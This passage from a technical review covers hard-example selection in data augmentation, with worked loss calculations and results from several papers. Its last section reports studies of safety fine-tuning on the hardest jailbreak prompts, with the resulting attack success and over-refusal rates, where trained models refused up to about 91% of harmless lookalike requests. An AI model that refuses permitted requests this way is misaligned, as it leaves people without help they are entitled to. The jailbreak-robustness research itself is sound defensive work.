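| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.98 |

When λ is small, concentrating the weight on a few copies incurs little penalty, and the objective approaches the loss on the single worst copy. As λ grows, the objective approaches the plain average. Yi and colleagues use λ = 1. Since the loss ℓ is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, e^ℓ equals 1/p, and each copy's weight is inversely proportional to p.

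Training against the worst weights also limits the loss under all other weights. If M is the maximum value of the bracket, then for any weights w

Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ ≤ M + λ KL(w ‖ u)

In the example, M is 1.72 minus a penalty of 0.41, or 1.31. Suppose that users' inputs resemble only the two hardest copies, in equal numbers. The KL divergence of those weights is ln 2, or 0.69, so the average loss can't exceed 1.31 + 0.69 = 2.00, and it is actually 1.6. As training lowers M, the limit falls for every mixture of the copies.

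### From soft weights to the top k

Softmax weights are never zero, so MMEL trains on every copy, even those with very little weight. Kamalloo and colleagues object that this reweighting "largely ignores sample efficiency". Their method trains only on the k highest-loss copies of each original.

Dropping the lower-loss copies solves a similar game, in which a cap of 1/k on each copy's weight replaces the penalty. The opponent's best move is then to give a weight of 1/k to each of the k highest-loss copies and zero to the others. With k = 2, the copies with losses of 0.9 and 2.3 each get a weight of 1/2, and the weighted loss is 1.6.

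Fan, Lyu and colleagues studied this quantity for whole training sets in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss* (2017). The average top-k loss is the mean of the k largest losses. It equals the plain average when k = n and the maximum when k = 1, so k plays roughly the same role as λ in MMEL. For the four copies, it is 0.9 at k = 4, 1.17 at k = 3, 1.6 at k = 2 and 2.3 at k = 1.

The average top-k loss is the mean of the k largest losses, so it can never be smaller than the k-th largest. With two possible labels, a wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.69, so if the average top-k loss is below 0.69, the model gets at most k − 1 copies wrong. A developer could try to lower the k-th largest loss directly, but *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that it is not convex, which makes it harder to minimise. The average top-k loss is a convex function of the individual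 losses. For a neural network this helps only partly, since the individual losses are not convex in the network's weights.

Fan and colleagues also show how to compute the average top-k loss without sorting. In slightly rearranged form, it is

min over τ ≥ 0 of [ τ + (1/k) Σ max(0, ℓᵢ − τ) ]

where τ is a threshold. For k = 2 in the example, τ = 0.9 gives 0.9 + ½(1.4) = 1.6. Only copies with losses above the threshold contribute to the sum.

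The same formula defines conditional value at risk, which finance uses to measure the average loss in the worst share of outcomes. Training on the two highest-loss copies out of four minimises the conditional value at risk for the worst half. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) apply the measure to perturbations of a single input, as a compromise between the average and the worst case. They argue that a few rare perturbations cause much of the drop in clean accuracy under worst-case training, so they aim for a model that withstands most perturbations.

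The connection to risk measures does not guarantee anything about new inputs. In *ESLM*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) use conditional value at risk to describe the selection of high-loss tokens when pretraining GPT-2 models. They call the link to robust optimisation an interpretation, because their method picks hard cases from the current batch using the current model, while classical theory considers a set of possible distributions that doesn't change with the batch or model. Selecting high-loss perturbed copies also depends on the current batch and model.

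### Why a few copies can do most of the work

The games explain which copies matter most for the worst case. A separate argument explains why training on only those copies might lose little. A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and turns the scores into probabilities. If z is the logit of the correct answer, the loss is

−ln p = −z + ln Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

and its derivative with respect to z is −(1 − p). The size of the push that a copy gives to the correct answer's logit is therefore 1 − p, which is close to 0 for an easy copy and close to 1 for a very hard one.

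| Loss | p | 1 − p | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 32% |
| 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 49% |

The two hardest copies account for about 81% of the total. With MMEL's weights at λ = 1, the hardest copy alone accounts for 82%, so a full training step on the other three adds little.

These shares are a rough guide to what training would lose. A copy's effect on the model's weights also depends on how strongly those weights influence its logits, which varies between copies. Ranking by loss also ignores the fact that different copies can push the weights in similar directions. If the two hardest copies of a review replace "Perfect" with "Spotless" and "Flawless", the model may learn little from the second that it didn't learn from the first, while an easier copy with a typo would teach it something different.

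Selection also takes extra computation, because finding the hardest copies means running the model on all of them. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) puts the computation for a forward pass at no more than a third of that for a full training step. If a forward pass takes 1 unit and a training step takes 3, scoring eight copies and training on the hardest takes 8 + 3 = 11 units. That is less than the 24 units for training on all eight, but nearly four times the 3 units for training on one picked at random. Developers can reduce the computation by scoring at lower numerical precision or reusing losses from an earlier pass through the data, and they can save time by spreading the scoring over extra machines.

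The saving should grow as the model improves, since more copies become easy. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, demonstrate this with a face detector. After 14,000 passes through the data, ordinary training still misclassified 0.13% of the training images, so only about one image in 769 was informative. With batches of 64, most updates contained no such image. Their method draws half of its examples at random and the other half with weights that grow with the loss. It classified every training image correctly after 30 passes, and its error on new images was 0.14%, against 0.35% for ordinary training. However, the researchers had first discarded every image that an earlier network got wrong, which probably removed most of the mislabelled images that cause trouble for such a method.

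If some model could fit every training example perfectly, its average loss and maximum loss would both be zero, and minimising either would give the same result. Training usually stops before the loss reaches zero. An average loss of 0.1 over 1,000 copies might then mean that every copy has a loss near 0.1, or that 980 have a loss of zero and 20 have a loss of 5. Lowering the maximum loss rules out the second case.

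Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler also prove that, under certain conditions, a small number of rare examples is enough. The typical examples rule out most wrong models, so the rare ones are needed only to rule out the rest. For instance, a face detector can learn from ordinary photos what eyes and an oval outline look like, then learn from a few photos of watermelons that an oval with eye-like marks isn't always a face. The proof requires the model to fit both the typical and the rare examples. Few rare examples are needed only if each remaining wrong model fails on a sizeable share of rare cases, because otherwise a small sample could miss its errors. By analogy, a model that has learned sentiment from thousands of ordinary reviews might need only a few misspelled ones, as long as it is trained to fit those too.

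### Why the scores need updating

The opponent's best weights depend on the model's losses, so they are best only for the model with those losses. Suppose four copies have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 2.3, and training on the two hardest changes the losses to 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4. The copy that was second easiest before training is now the hardest.

A developer who kept the old ranking would train again on the last two copies, which now account for 45% of the summed 1 − p. That is slightly worse than choosing two copies at random, which would account for 50% on average. Rescoring would select the copies with losses of 0.8 and 0.4, which account for 67%. MMEL recomputes its weights at every training step, although it generates the copies only once.

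The advantage of selection has also shrunk in this example, from 81% to 67%, because the losses are closer together. When all the copies are about equally hard, rescoring them to pick the hardest is barely better than choosing at random.

### Perturbations outside the pool

Everything so far concerns copies already in the pool. Pruthi and colleagues' definition of robustness requires a model to answer correctly on every permitted perturbation, so it involves the maximum loss over a much larger set. The highest loss in the pool cannot exceed that maximum and may be far below it.

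MMEL's limit on the loss doesn't help with copies outside the pool. Such a copy has a weight of zero in u, so if w gives it any weight, the KL divergence becomes infinite and so does the limit.

Robey and colleagues show how large the gap can be for images. They trained classifiers on the hardest of a set of random pixel changes, then tested them on random changes and on changes found by a search. Their main results are for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos of ten kinds of object.

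| Training | Correct on at least 99% of random changes | Correct under a searched attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Hardest random changes | 88.55% | 0.71% |
| Changes found by search | 82.32% | 47.07% |

Training on the hardest random changes gave the best protection against random changes but none against searched changes. It did help somewhat on handwritten digits, where accuracy under the searched attack was 26%, compared with almost zero for ordinary training and 94% for training on searched changes. The size of the gap may be different for text, because pixels can vary continuously and words can't. The cause is the same, because ranking random changes does not reveal the ones that only a search would find.

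### Mislabelled and unlearnable copies

High-loss selection assumes that a high loss marks something the model should learn. Suppose a mask-and-refill program adds a fifth copy, "Terrible performance by the actor", which keeps the original's label, "positive". A good classifier gives "positive" a probability of about 1%, so the loss is 4.6, twice that of the hardest correctly labeled copy.

| Copy | Loss | Equal weights | Softmax weights, λ = 1 | Top two |
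|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Correct label | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Correct label | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Correct label | 2.3 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Wrong label | 4.6 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

The mislabelled copy has the highest loss. With k = 1, it would be the only copy of this review the model trains on, and the model would learn that "terrible" is praise. A better classifier makes this problem worse because it gives the wrong label an even lower probability, which raises the loss on that copy.

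If each of eight copies has an independent 5% chance of a wrong label, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. If a mislabelled copy always has the highest loss, selecting the highest-loss copy of each original therefore raises the error rate from 5% to 34%. A 10% error rate rises to 57%.

Some copies are unlearnable even though their label isn't exactly wrong. Random deletion might reduce the review to "performance by the actor", which doesn't show whether the reviewer was pleased. Without memorising the sentence, a model can do no better than give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. Once the losses on the other copies fall below that, the uninformative copy ranks highest from then on.

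Fan and colleagues show that, for two-way classification with a very large training set, top-k training can cope with such examples only if k/n is at least the error rate of the best possible classifier. Otherwise, the k hardest examples could all be ones that no classifier can get right, and the rest would not affect training. For the hinge loss, a common alternative to the logarithmic loss, k/n above twice that error rate is enough. The theorem explains why training on the single hardest example fails on noisy data. The theorem covers selection across a whole training set, so it doesn't set an exact limit for choosing among the copies of one original.

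Mindermann and colleagues tested training on only the highest-loss tenth of each large batch. On clean CIFAR-10 photos, this reached 90% accuracy, compared with 87% for random selection. When they randomly switched the labels of 10% of the photos, high-loss selection fell to 28%, while random selection still reached 85%. They selected a tenth of the photos and mislabeled a tenth, so wrong labels could have filled nearly every training batch. On the short film reviews in SST-2, high-loss selection did worse than random selection even without added errors, at 87% against 90%. On the CoLA grammar task, it did slightly better, at 78% against 76%. In all these experiments, they selected from original training examples. Perturbed copies probably have more wrong labels, since human judges disagreed with the expected label on more than a quarter of the adversarial texts that Dyrmishi and colleagues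 collected.

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler suggest training on a random subsample small enough to miss the outliers but large enough to include some of the useful rare examples. In their worked example, this has at least a 97% chance of success, but it requires about 4,600 rare examples for every outlier. A pool in which 5% of the copies have wrong labels falls far short of that ratio.

### Replacing the label

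Yi and colleagues deal with mislabelled copies by discarding the original's label. When they masked "She" in "She is my daughter", BERT's five most likely words included "He". "He is my daughter" is not an acceptable sentence, so the original's label would be wrong for this copy if the task were to judge acceptability. They therefore take each copy's label from a teacher, a BERT model that they had already fine-tuned on the task. The loss then measures how far the model's probabilities are from the teacher's.

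If the teacher and the model both give "Terrible performance by the actor" a 1% chance of being positive, the loss drops from 4.6 to 0.06, and the copy moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, MMEL averaged 84.5 with predicted labels and 78.1 with the original ones, which was worse than using no copies (83.5).

A serious weakness of this method for robustness is that the same perturbations can fool both the teacher and the model. The BERT classifier described earlier was almost certain that "Spotless performance by the actor" was negative. If a similar classifier is the teacher, it labels the copy "negative", and the copy's loss falls from about 5.3 to 0.03. Selection then skips the kind of copy that adversarial augmentation is meant to find. A teacher's labels are therefore useful only on perturbations that the teacher handles well.

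One variant of MMEL uses the model's own prediction on the original as the target. On ImageNet, a large set of photos, it lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points compared with ordinary augmentation. Yi and colleagues attribute the drop to inaccurate predictions on the original photos.

### Selecting by reducible loss

Mindermann and colleagues keep the labels but rank candidate examples by how much training on each one would reduce the loss on a separate held-out set. Training on every candidate to find out would be far too slow. By Bayes' rule, however, a candidate helps to predict the held-out answers exactly as much as the held-out answers help to predict the candidate's label, so it is enough to compare the loss on the candidate with and without training on the held-out data.

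Their method approximates this with

reducible loss = loss of the current model − loss of a reference model trained on the held-out data

A high loss for the reference model suggests that the label can't be learned from other examples. The following table adds made-up reference losses to the five copies.

| Copy | Current loss | Reference loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
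| Correct label | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Correct label | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Correct label | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Wrong label | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 |

The copy with a loss of 2.3 ranks first again, and the mislabelled copy ranks third. Easy copies still rank low because they have little loss to remove. In the CIFAR-10 test with 10% wrong labels, selection by reducible loss reached 91% accuracy, compared with 28% for selection by plain loss.

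The reference model can be small, and developers can reuse it for many training runs. But the approximation is rough. In a check on handwritten digits, the final ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with the ranking from the most exact version the researchers could compute.

Like the teacher in MMEL, the reference model can share the current model's weaknesses. If its held-out data contain only ordinary reviews, it may also have a loss of 5.3 on "Spotless performance by the actor". The reducible loss is then zero, so the method treats a useful adversarial copy like a mislabeled example. The method also ranks unusual inputs lower by design, on the grounds that they contribute little to the held-out loss. To use it for robustness, a developer would probably need held-out data that include perturbed copies whose labels people have checked.

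It is also unclear how much computing time selection by reducible loss saves once the computation it requires is counted. Mindermann and colleagues mostly measure passes through the training data and leave out the time spent on scoring. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) pretrained BERT-style models on web text for a fixed amount of computing time. After 24 hours, the loss on unseen text was 2.10 with ordinary training, 2.16 with selection by reducible loss, and 2.18 with a method that favours high-loss examples. In a 12-hour comparison that did not count selection time, selection by reducible loss did slightly better than ordinary training on unseen text (a loss of 2.19 against 2.21) but worse on GLUE (a score of 77.2 against 77.8).

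Selection could help more in fine-tuning on a pool of copies than in pretraining on web text, because the pool contains more redundancy to remove. Kaddour and colleagues' main runs never repeated a text, whereas a pool may hold eight versions of every sentence, many of them easy. However, scoring the copies still takes extra compute, as it does in pretraining.

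## Experiments comparing the hardest copies with random ones and with all of them

An experiment on high-loss selection needs two comparisons. If a model trained on the hardest copies beats one trained on the same number of random copies from the same pool, the choice of copies mattered. If it also does at least as well as a model trained on the whole pool, dropping the easy copies did no harm. In 2022 Kamalloo and colleagues made both comparisons, but they measured accuracy on ordinary text. A 2026 study of safety training compared hard prompts with random ones and measured attack success. Training on the hard prompts stopped more attacks but also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

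### The hardest one or two copies of each example

Kamalloo and colleagues call their method Glitter. They made copies with EDA, back-translation and mask-and-refill. Each example had a pool of 8 to 12 copies, and the model trained on every original and its one or two hardest copies.

They tested random choice on four GLUE tasks, using RoBERTa-base, a later version of BERT. The tasks are to judge whether a short film review is positive (SST), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI) and whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). Scores are percentage accuracy, except on MRPC, where F1 combines the share of paraphrases the model finds with the share of its reported paraphrases that are real.

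| Copies used in training | SST | MRPC (F1) | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest two of eight (one of eight for RTE) | 95.8 | 92.8 | 93.4 | 85.9 |
| Same number, chosen at random | 94.3 | 91.4 | 93.2 | 84.5 |
| All copies | 95.1 | 92.2 | 93.3 | 84.8 |

Training on the hardest copies gave the best results on all four tasks. Random copies did worse than the full pool on all four, so using fewer copies hurts performance, but choosing the hardest ones more than made up for that.

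The margins are small, though. These scores come from the RTE development set, which has only 277 sentence pairs, so a gap of 1.4 points is a difference of four pairs. Kamalloo and colleagues also trained some of the models ten times each. On RTE, models trained with the hardest copies averaged 85.6% and those trained with the full pool averaged 84.4%, each with a spread of 0.7 points. On SST the averages were 95.7% and 95.4%, and on QNLI both were 93.4%. The ten-run comparison did not include randomly chosen copies.

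Kamalloo and colleagues' results with smaller pools also seem quite noisy. The advantage of selecting should fade steadily as the pool shrinks towards the number of copies selected. But on SST, accuracy fell from 95.8% with eight copies to 94.7% with six, then rose to 95.0% with four. On RTE, the corresponding figures were 85.9%, 86.3% and 85.7%. They conclude that the method needs a sufficiently large pool and that the best size depends on the task, but some of these changes are nearly as large as the gap between the hardest copies and random ones.

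In these tests, the researchers first trained a RoBERTa model on the original data, then used it as a teacher for a new RoBERTa model. The new model learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of the original labels, and a copy counted as hard if the two models gave very different probabilities for it. As in MMEL, using a teacher keeps many mislabelled copies from ranking high, so the comparison with random choice avoids much of the problem with ranking by the loss on the original label.

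Kamalloo and colleagues tried discarding copies before training if a model's confidence was below 0.7 or 0.9, or if its predicted label differed from the original's. The filters made little difference to training on all copies, except that the 0.9 limit lowered the RTE score by one point. They mostly lowered Glitter's scores, by up to 1.8 points. Kamalloo and colleagues take this as a sign that Glitter doesn't need a filtered pool. That is plausible when a teacher supplies new labels, but it is poor guidance for a developer who keeps the original ones, since Yi and colleagues found that using their copies with the original labels was worse than not using them at all.

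### Selected copies against the full pool

Kamalloo and colleagues compared Glitter with the full pool in many more settings than with random choice. They used RoBERTa-base in some experiments, and in others they trained DistilRoBERTa, a smaller model, to imitate a larger RoBERTa teacher. The GLUE figures in the table are averages over eight tasks. SQuAD tests whether a model can find answers in a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can choose the most sensible ending to a description.

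| Setting | No copies | All copies | Hardest one or two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, RoBERTa-base with a teacher of the same size | 84.9 | 84.9 | 85.4 |
| GLUE, RoBERTa-base with consistency training | 84.7 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| GLUE, DistilRoBERTa, EDA copies | 81.7 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| GLUE, DistilRoBERTa, back-translated copies | 81.7 | 82.1 | 82.3 |
| GLUE, DistilRoBERTa, mask-and-refill copies | 81.7 | 82.6 | 83.0 |
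| SQuAD, DistilRoBERTa, exact answers | 81.1 | 81.8 | 83.6 |
| HellaSwag, DistilRoBERTa | 42.5 | 41.8 | 44.1 |

Selecting the hardest copies never lowered the average score. In consistency training, which teaches the model to give the same output for a copy as for its original, using the full pool made the model perform worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Selection recovered most of that drop but did not beat ordinary fine-tuning. Selection brought no improvement with EDA copies. The largest improvements came on SQuAD and HellaSwag.

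Selection also saved time. With DistilRoBERTa, training was 50% faster with one copy out of eight than with all eight, and 30% faster with two. On three of the four tasks used for the random comparison, scoring eight copies and training on two took slightly less time than training on six without scoring. This is consistent with the earlier estimate that scoring a copy takes about one unit of computation and training on it about three. By that estimate, scoring eight copies, then training on two of them and the original, takes 8 + 9 = 17 units, while training on six copies and the original takes 21.

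Random choice skips the scoring, so at 9 units it needs much less computation than Glitter for the same number of copies. A fairer comparison is with a model trained for the same time on more unselected copies. Kamalloo and colleagues trained models on one to eight copies per example and plotted accuracy against training time. Glitter was more accurate for the same training time on all four tasks.

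They also tested the models on data from other sources. The gains on SQuAD carried over well to questions about Wikipedia, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, where training on the hardest copies beat training on all copies by 1.4 to 2.2 points. Classification results were mixed. A RoBERTa-base model trained on SST reached 91.7% on the longer IMDB reviews with selected copies, 91.6% with all copies and 91.9% with none. Selection helped slightly on HANS, a test in which words shared by two sentences are a misleading clue, giving 74.6% against 73.9% with all copies and 73.5% with none. For DistilRoBERTa models, training on all copies gave the best results on three outside test sets, by roughly one point.

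Kamalloo and colleagues found evidence that the hardest copies can improve accuracy and save training time. However, they did not attack any of these models, and a model can gain a point of accuracy on ordinary reviews and still be just as easy to fool with "Spotless".

### Weighting the copies instead of discarding them

Yi and colleagues kept every copy and gave the high-loss ones more weight, using the softmax weights derived in the previous section. They fine-tuned BERT-base on GLUE with five mask-and-refill copies per example, labelled by a teacher. For comparison, they weighted the same copies equally.

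| Training | GLUE average, test data | Hours on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| No copies | 79.6 | 21.5 |
| Copies with equal weights | 79.7 | 31.6 |
| Copies with equal weights, trained for longer | 80.1 | 107.5 |
| Copies weighted by loss | 80.5 | 31.8 |

Weighting by loss raised the test average by 0.8 points over equal weights and took almost no extra time. The gain was smaller on the development data, where it scored 84.5 against 84.1 for equal weights. Its test average also varied less between runs, with a spread of 0.17 points against 0.50. On images, where cropping and flipping rarely change the right answer, weighting by loss beat equal weights by 0.2 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.8 to 1.1 points on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photos with 100 kinds of object.

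Kamalloo and colleagues reimplemented this method on RoBERTa-base. Glitter matched or slightly beat it on all five GLUE tasks they tried, with a gap of 1.1 points on SST and 0.1 to 0.3 points on the other four. Discarding the easy copies therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy compared with giving them small weights. Like Kamalloo and colleagues, Yi and colleagues measured accuracy on unaltered text.

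### Easy copies and random seeds

Beating the full pool of copies is not enough to show that hard copies are the right ones to keep. In *How to choose "Good" Samples for Text Data Augmentation*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) beat the full pool with nearly the opposite rule. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on SST-5, a set of film reviews with five grades of sentiment, and used EDA to make 34,176 copies, four for each review. They kept only the copies for which a teacher model, trained on the original reviews, predicted the original's label with high confidence.

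This rule kept 584 copies, less than 2% of the pool. Accuracy was 54.2% with no copies, 54.4% with all of them and 55.5% with the 584. The researchers then brought back rejected copies that shared many words with their originals and met a fluency criterion. With the resulting 23,765 copies, accuracy rose to 56.6%. They did not train on 584 or 23,765 random copies, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from choosing these particular copies.

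Wrong labels may explain why confident copies helped here. With five grades of sentiment, a small edit can easily move a review from one grade to the next. Training on copies with randomly deleted words lowered accuracy to 52.9%, while synonym replacement raised it to 54.8%. Lin and colleagues' rule removes copies whose original label looks wrong. Kamalloo and colleagues had a teacher relabel the copies, so they could look for hard ones. The two results are compatible. A developer might do well to remove copies with doubtful labels first and then rank the remaining copies, although the filtering test on Glitter does not support doing both when a teacher relabels the copies.

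Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024), in *Use Random Selection for Now*, recommend randomly selecting the seed examples that go into a language model's prompt when it paraphrases existing texts or writes new ones. This selection happens before generating any texts, and they trained the classifier on all the generated texts without ranking them.

The experiment covered seven datasets, three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three random draws of the starting data, for 63 cases. Each case began with 20 examples per label, and the language model wrote up to five new texts for each. The researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on the results and recorded which of ten ways of choosing seeds gave the best classifier. One way was to choose hard seeds, meaning examples whose correct label got the lowest average probability from a classifier early in training.

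If all ten methods were equally good, each would win about six cases. On test data from the same source, random seeds won 20 cases and hard seeds won three. On data from other sources, random seeds won six, hard seeds won seven, and the most successful method won 14. That method had the language model write some texts first, then used the ones least similar to a given example as seeds. Cegin and colleagues describe the improvements over random or no seeds as marginal.

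A hard seed need not produce hard texts. A language model given a confusing film review may write a clear one, and the classifier may mislabel a paraphrase of a plain review. The study is good evidence against spending effort on choosing seeds by difficulty, but it does not settle whether to rank the generated texts.

### Worst-case variants and noisy text

In *Small Data, Big Noise* (Findings of ACL 2026), Cohen, Simai and Shaham study parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which updates only a small number of weights, as LoRA does. They focus on tasks with few training examples and test models on both clean and noisy text. Their method, SDBN, comes in three versions.

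SDBN-p, the version for tasks with written answers, is closest to Glitter. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 writes 5 or 10 variants of each training input, with typos, rewordings and changes of style, and the model trains on the variant that gives it the highest loss. The researchers reused the same five variants of each input throughout training on SQuAD, but generated ten new ones for every pass through TweetQA, a set of questions about tweets. Every model in the table trained on 200 original examples using LoRA.

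| Model and task | Test text | No copies | EDA copies | Highest-loss variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, SQuAD (exact answers) | Clean | 58.9 | 58.9 | 59.8 |
| | Swapped words | 32.4 | 32.4 | 35.1 |
| | Words replaced by sound-alikes | 47.3 | 48.0 | 52.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, TweetQA (F1) | Clean | 68.1 | 70.0 | 80.8 |
| | Deleted characters | 51.6 | 53.1 | 65.6 |
| | Deleted words | 56.1 | 55.0 | 64.2 |
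| Qwen-2.5-7B, SQuAD (exact answers) | Clean | 58.0 | 59.5 | 72.8 |
| | Keyboard typos | 47.4 | 50.1 | 69.0 |
| | Doubled characters | 48.3 | 50.3 | 69.5 |

The highest-loss variants gave the best score in every row. Some of the gain on noisy text comes from learning the task better. Llama-2-7B improved by 12.7 points on clean TweetQA questions and by 14.0 on questions with deleted characters, so the deletions lowered its score by almost as much as before. Qwen-2.5-7B became more robust, since keyboard typos lowered its score by 10.6 points without the variants and by 3.8 with them.

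Cohen and colleagues did not train on a random variant from the same pool, so it is unknown how much of this is due to picking the worst one. Comparing with their EDA models does not isolate the selection rule, because EDA changes whole words, made only one copy per example, and replaced the original only half the time. Training on any of the variants might have given much of the benefit, since both the training data and the test contained typos. For example, one variant that GPT-5.2 wrote turns "campus" into "camtpus".

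The version for character errors, SDBN-h, picks one kind of edit at random, such as deleting a character, and applies it at each position in the sentence to produce one candidate per character. It then uses a single gradient to identify the candidate likely to raise the loss most, much as HotFlip does. The model trains on these candidates for part of each batch and on small changes to the embeddings for the rest.

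Cohen and colleagues tested it on DeBERTa-v3, another relative of BERT, with LoRA and 1,000 training examples from BLESS, where the task is to name the relation between two words. Accuracy rose from 60.7% to 65.1% with a deleted character, from 56.8% to 62.8% with two characters swapped and from 68.5% to 72.5% with a character doubled, all edits that were also used in training. Clean accuracy stayed about the same, at 89.6% against 89.8%. The comparison groups were trained with no noise or with noise on the embeddings, and none with random character edits. Ebrahimi and colleagues included such a group in their HotFlip experiments and found that training on random edits gave almost no protection against edits chosen by a search. Random edits might protect against random typos nearly as well as chosen ones do.

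The basic version of SDBN alters only the embeddings, and its results suggest that the benefit depends on having little data and few trainable weights. On a small part of Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' questions, it improved LoRA by 19.6 points and full fine-tuning by only 0.9, averaged across clean and noisy text. LoRA's largest gain, 23.6 points, was on clean text. In a separate test with BERT-base, LoRA's gain on clean questions shrank from 7.0 points with 5% of the training data to 0.2 with all of it.

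Choosing the highest-loss variant raised the time for one LoRA training step from 116 to 212 milliseconds, not counting the time GPT-5.2 takes to write the variants, but did not change memory use. All the noise in these tests came from fixed kinds of edits, and the researchers did not search for edits that would fool the trained models.

### Hard prompts in safety training

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours and kept the 16 that were best at drawing harmful answers from the model they were about to train. They then applied the embedding attack from CAT to these prompts during training.

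Selection had a large effect in this experiment. Training on the best 16 prompts gave 78% robustness, compared with 39% for the worst 16. The single best prompt gave 46%, so having several prompts mattered too. But the worst 16 of 1,000 prompts may draw out almost nothing harmful, so a random 16 would be a more useful comparison.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) compared hard prompts with random ones in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned two Meta chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play. They started with 5,000 such prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection. They selected from the whole pool, since these were separate prompts rather than several copies of each original.

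For each prompt, the model that they were about to train wrote 64 answers. Three other models judged every answer, and an answer counted as harmful if at least two of them called it harmful. The prompt's score is its harmful rate:

h = harmful answers / 64

A prompt was eligible for training only if 0 < h < 1. If h is 0, the model already resists the prompt and has nothing to learn from it. If h is 1, there is no safe answer to use as a training target. On the 8B model, 2,607 prompts never produced a harmful answer and 5 always did, which left 2,388 eligible prompts. On the 3B model, 2,488 were eligible. The researchers picked one safe answer to each prompt at random and used it as the target in every training set that included the prompt, so that differences in results between the sets couldn't come from the choice of answer.

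Ranking by h is closely related to ranking by loss. The model gives a safe answer with probability about 1 − h, so the loss on "the answer is safe" is −ln(1 − h), which rises with h. The usual training loss differs because it depends on the exact words of the target. Gupta and colleagues computed the scores only once, before training.

They built five training sets:

| Set | Prompts | Order |
|---|---|---|
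| Hard | Eligible jailbreaks | Highest harmful rate first |
| Random | Eligible jailbreaks | Random |
| Control | Ordinary harmless requests | Random |
| Hard-Mixed | The Hard set, alternating with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | As in Hard |
| Random-Mixed | The Random set, alternating with the same harmless prompts | As in Random |

The harmless lookalikes include elaborate role-play that leads to an innocent question. The model wrote four answers to each prompt. The researchers used a prompt only if at least one answer was not a refusal, and they made that answer the target.

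Training went through each set once, in order. The main results come from the point where each model had seen half of the eligible jailbreaks, the hardest half for the Hard model and a random half for the Random model. The researchers stopped there because the remaining prompts in the Hard set were very easy. On the 8B model, 39% of them had produced just one harmful answer in 64.

The contrast between the hardest half and the random half is weaker than it sounds. The hardest half for the 8B model included prompts with harmful rates as low as about 9%, a loss of only 0.10, and just 436 of its 1,194 prompts had a harmful rate of 40% or more. A random half would contain about half of those 436 and share about half of its prompts with the hardest half. The Hard model was also trained on the most difficult prompts first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of choosing hard prompts from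 that of starting with them.

The next table gives the main results on new WildJailbreak prompts as percentages. Attack success is the share of all harmful prompts that got a harmful answer. Over-refusal is the share of harmless lookalikes that the model refused.

| Training | 8B attack success | 8B over-refusal | 3B attack success | 3B over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 20.1 | 14.3 |
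| Control | 12.8 | 32.4 | 11.8 | 17.6 |
| Hard | 2.1 | 83.8 | 1.1 | 90.0 |
| Random | 3.1 | 78.6 | 0.9 | 91.4 |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1 | 49.0 | 3.4 | 66.2 |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 52.4 |

When the training set contained no harmless lookalikes, the choice of jailbreaks hardly mattered. The Hard set did one point better on the 8B model and 0.2 points worse on the 3B. Both sets taught the models to refuse nearly everything that resembled a jailbreak, so few attacks succeeded and a better choice of prompts could do little to reduce them further. Refusals of plain harmless requests also rose, from about 5% to between 32% and 55%. The Control set caused no such jump, so the jailbreak data must be responsible.

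With the lookalikes mixed in, training on the hardest half instead of the random half cut attack success by about a third on the 8B model and by half on the 3B. Hard-Mixed also had lower attack success than Random-Mixed on WildGuardMix, a second collection of jailbreaks, at 2.9% against 4.4% on the 8B model and 1.8% against 3.8% on the 3B. The untrained 8B model's rate there was 3.2%, so Hard-Mixed barely improved it and Random-Mixed made it slightly worse.

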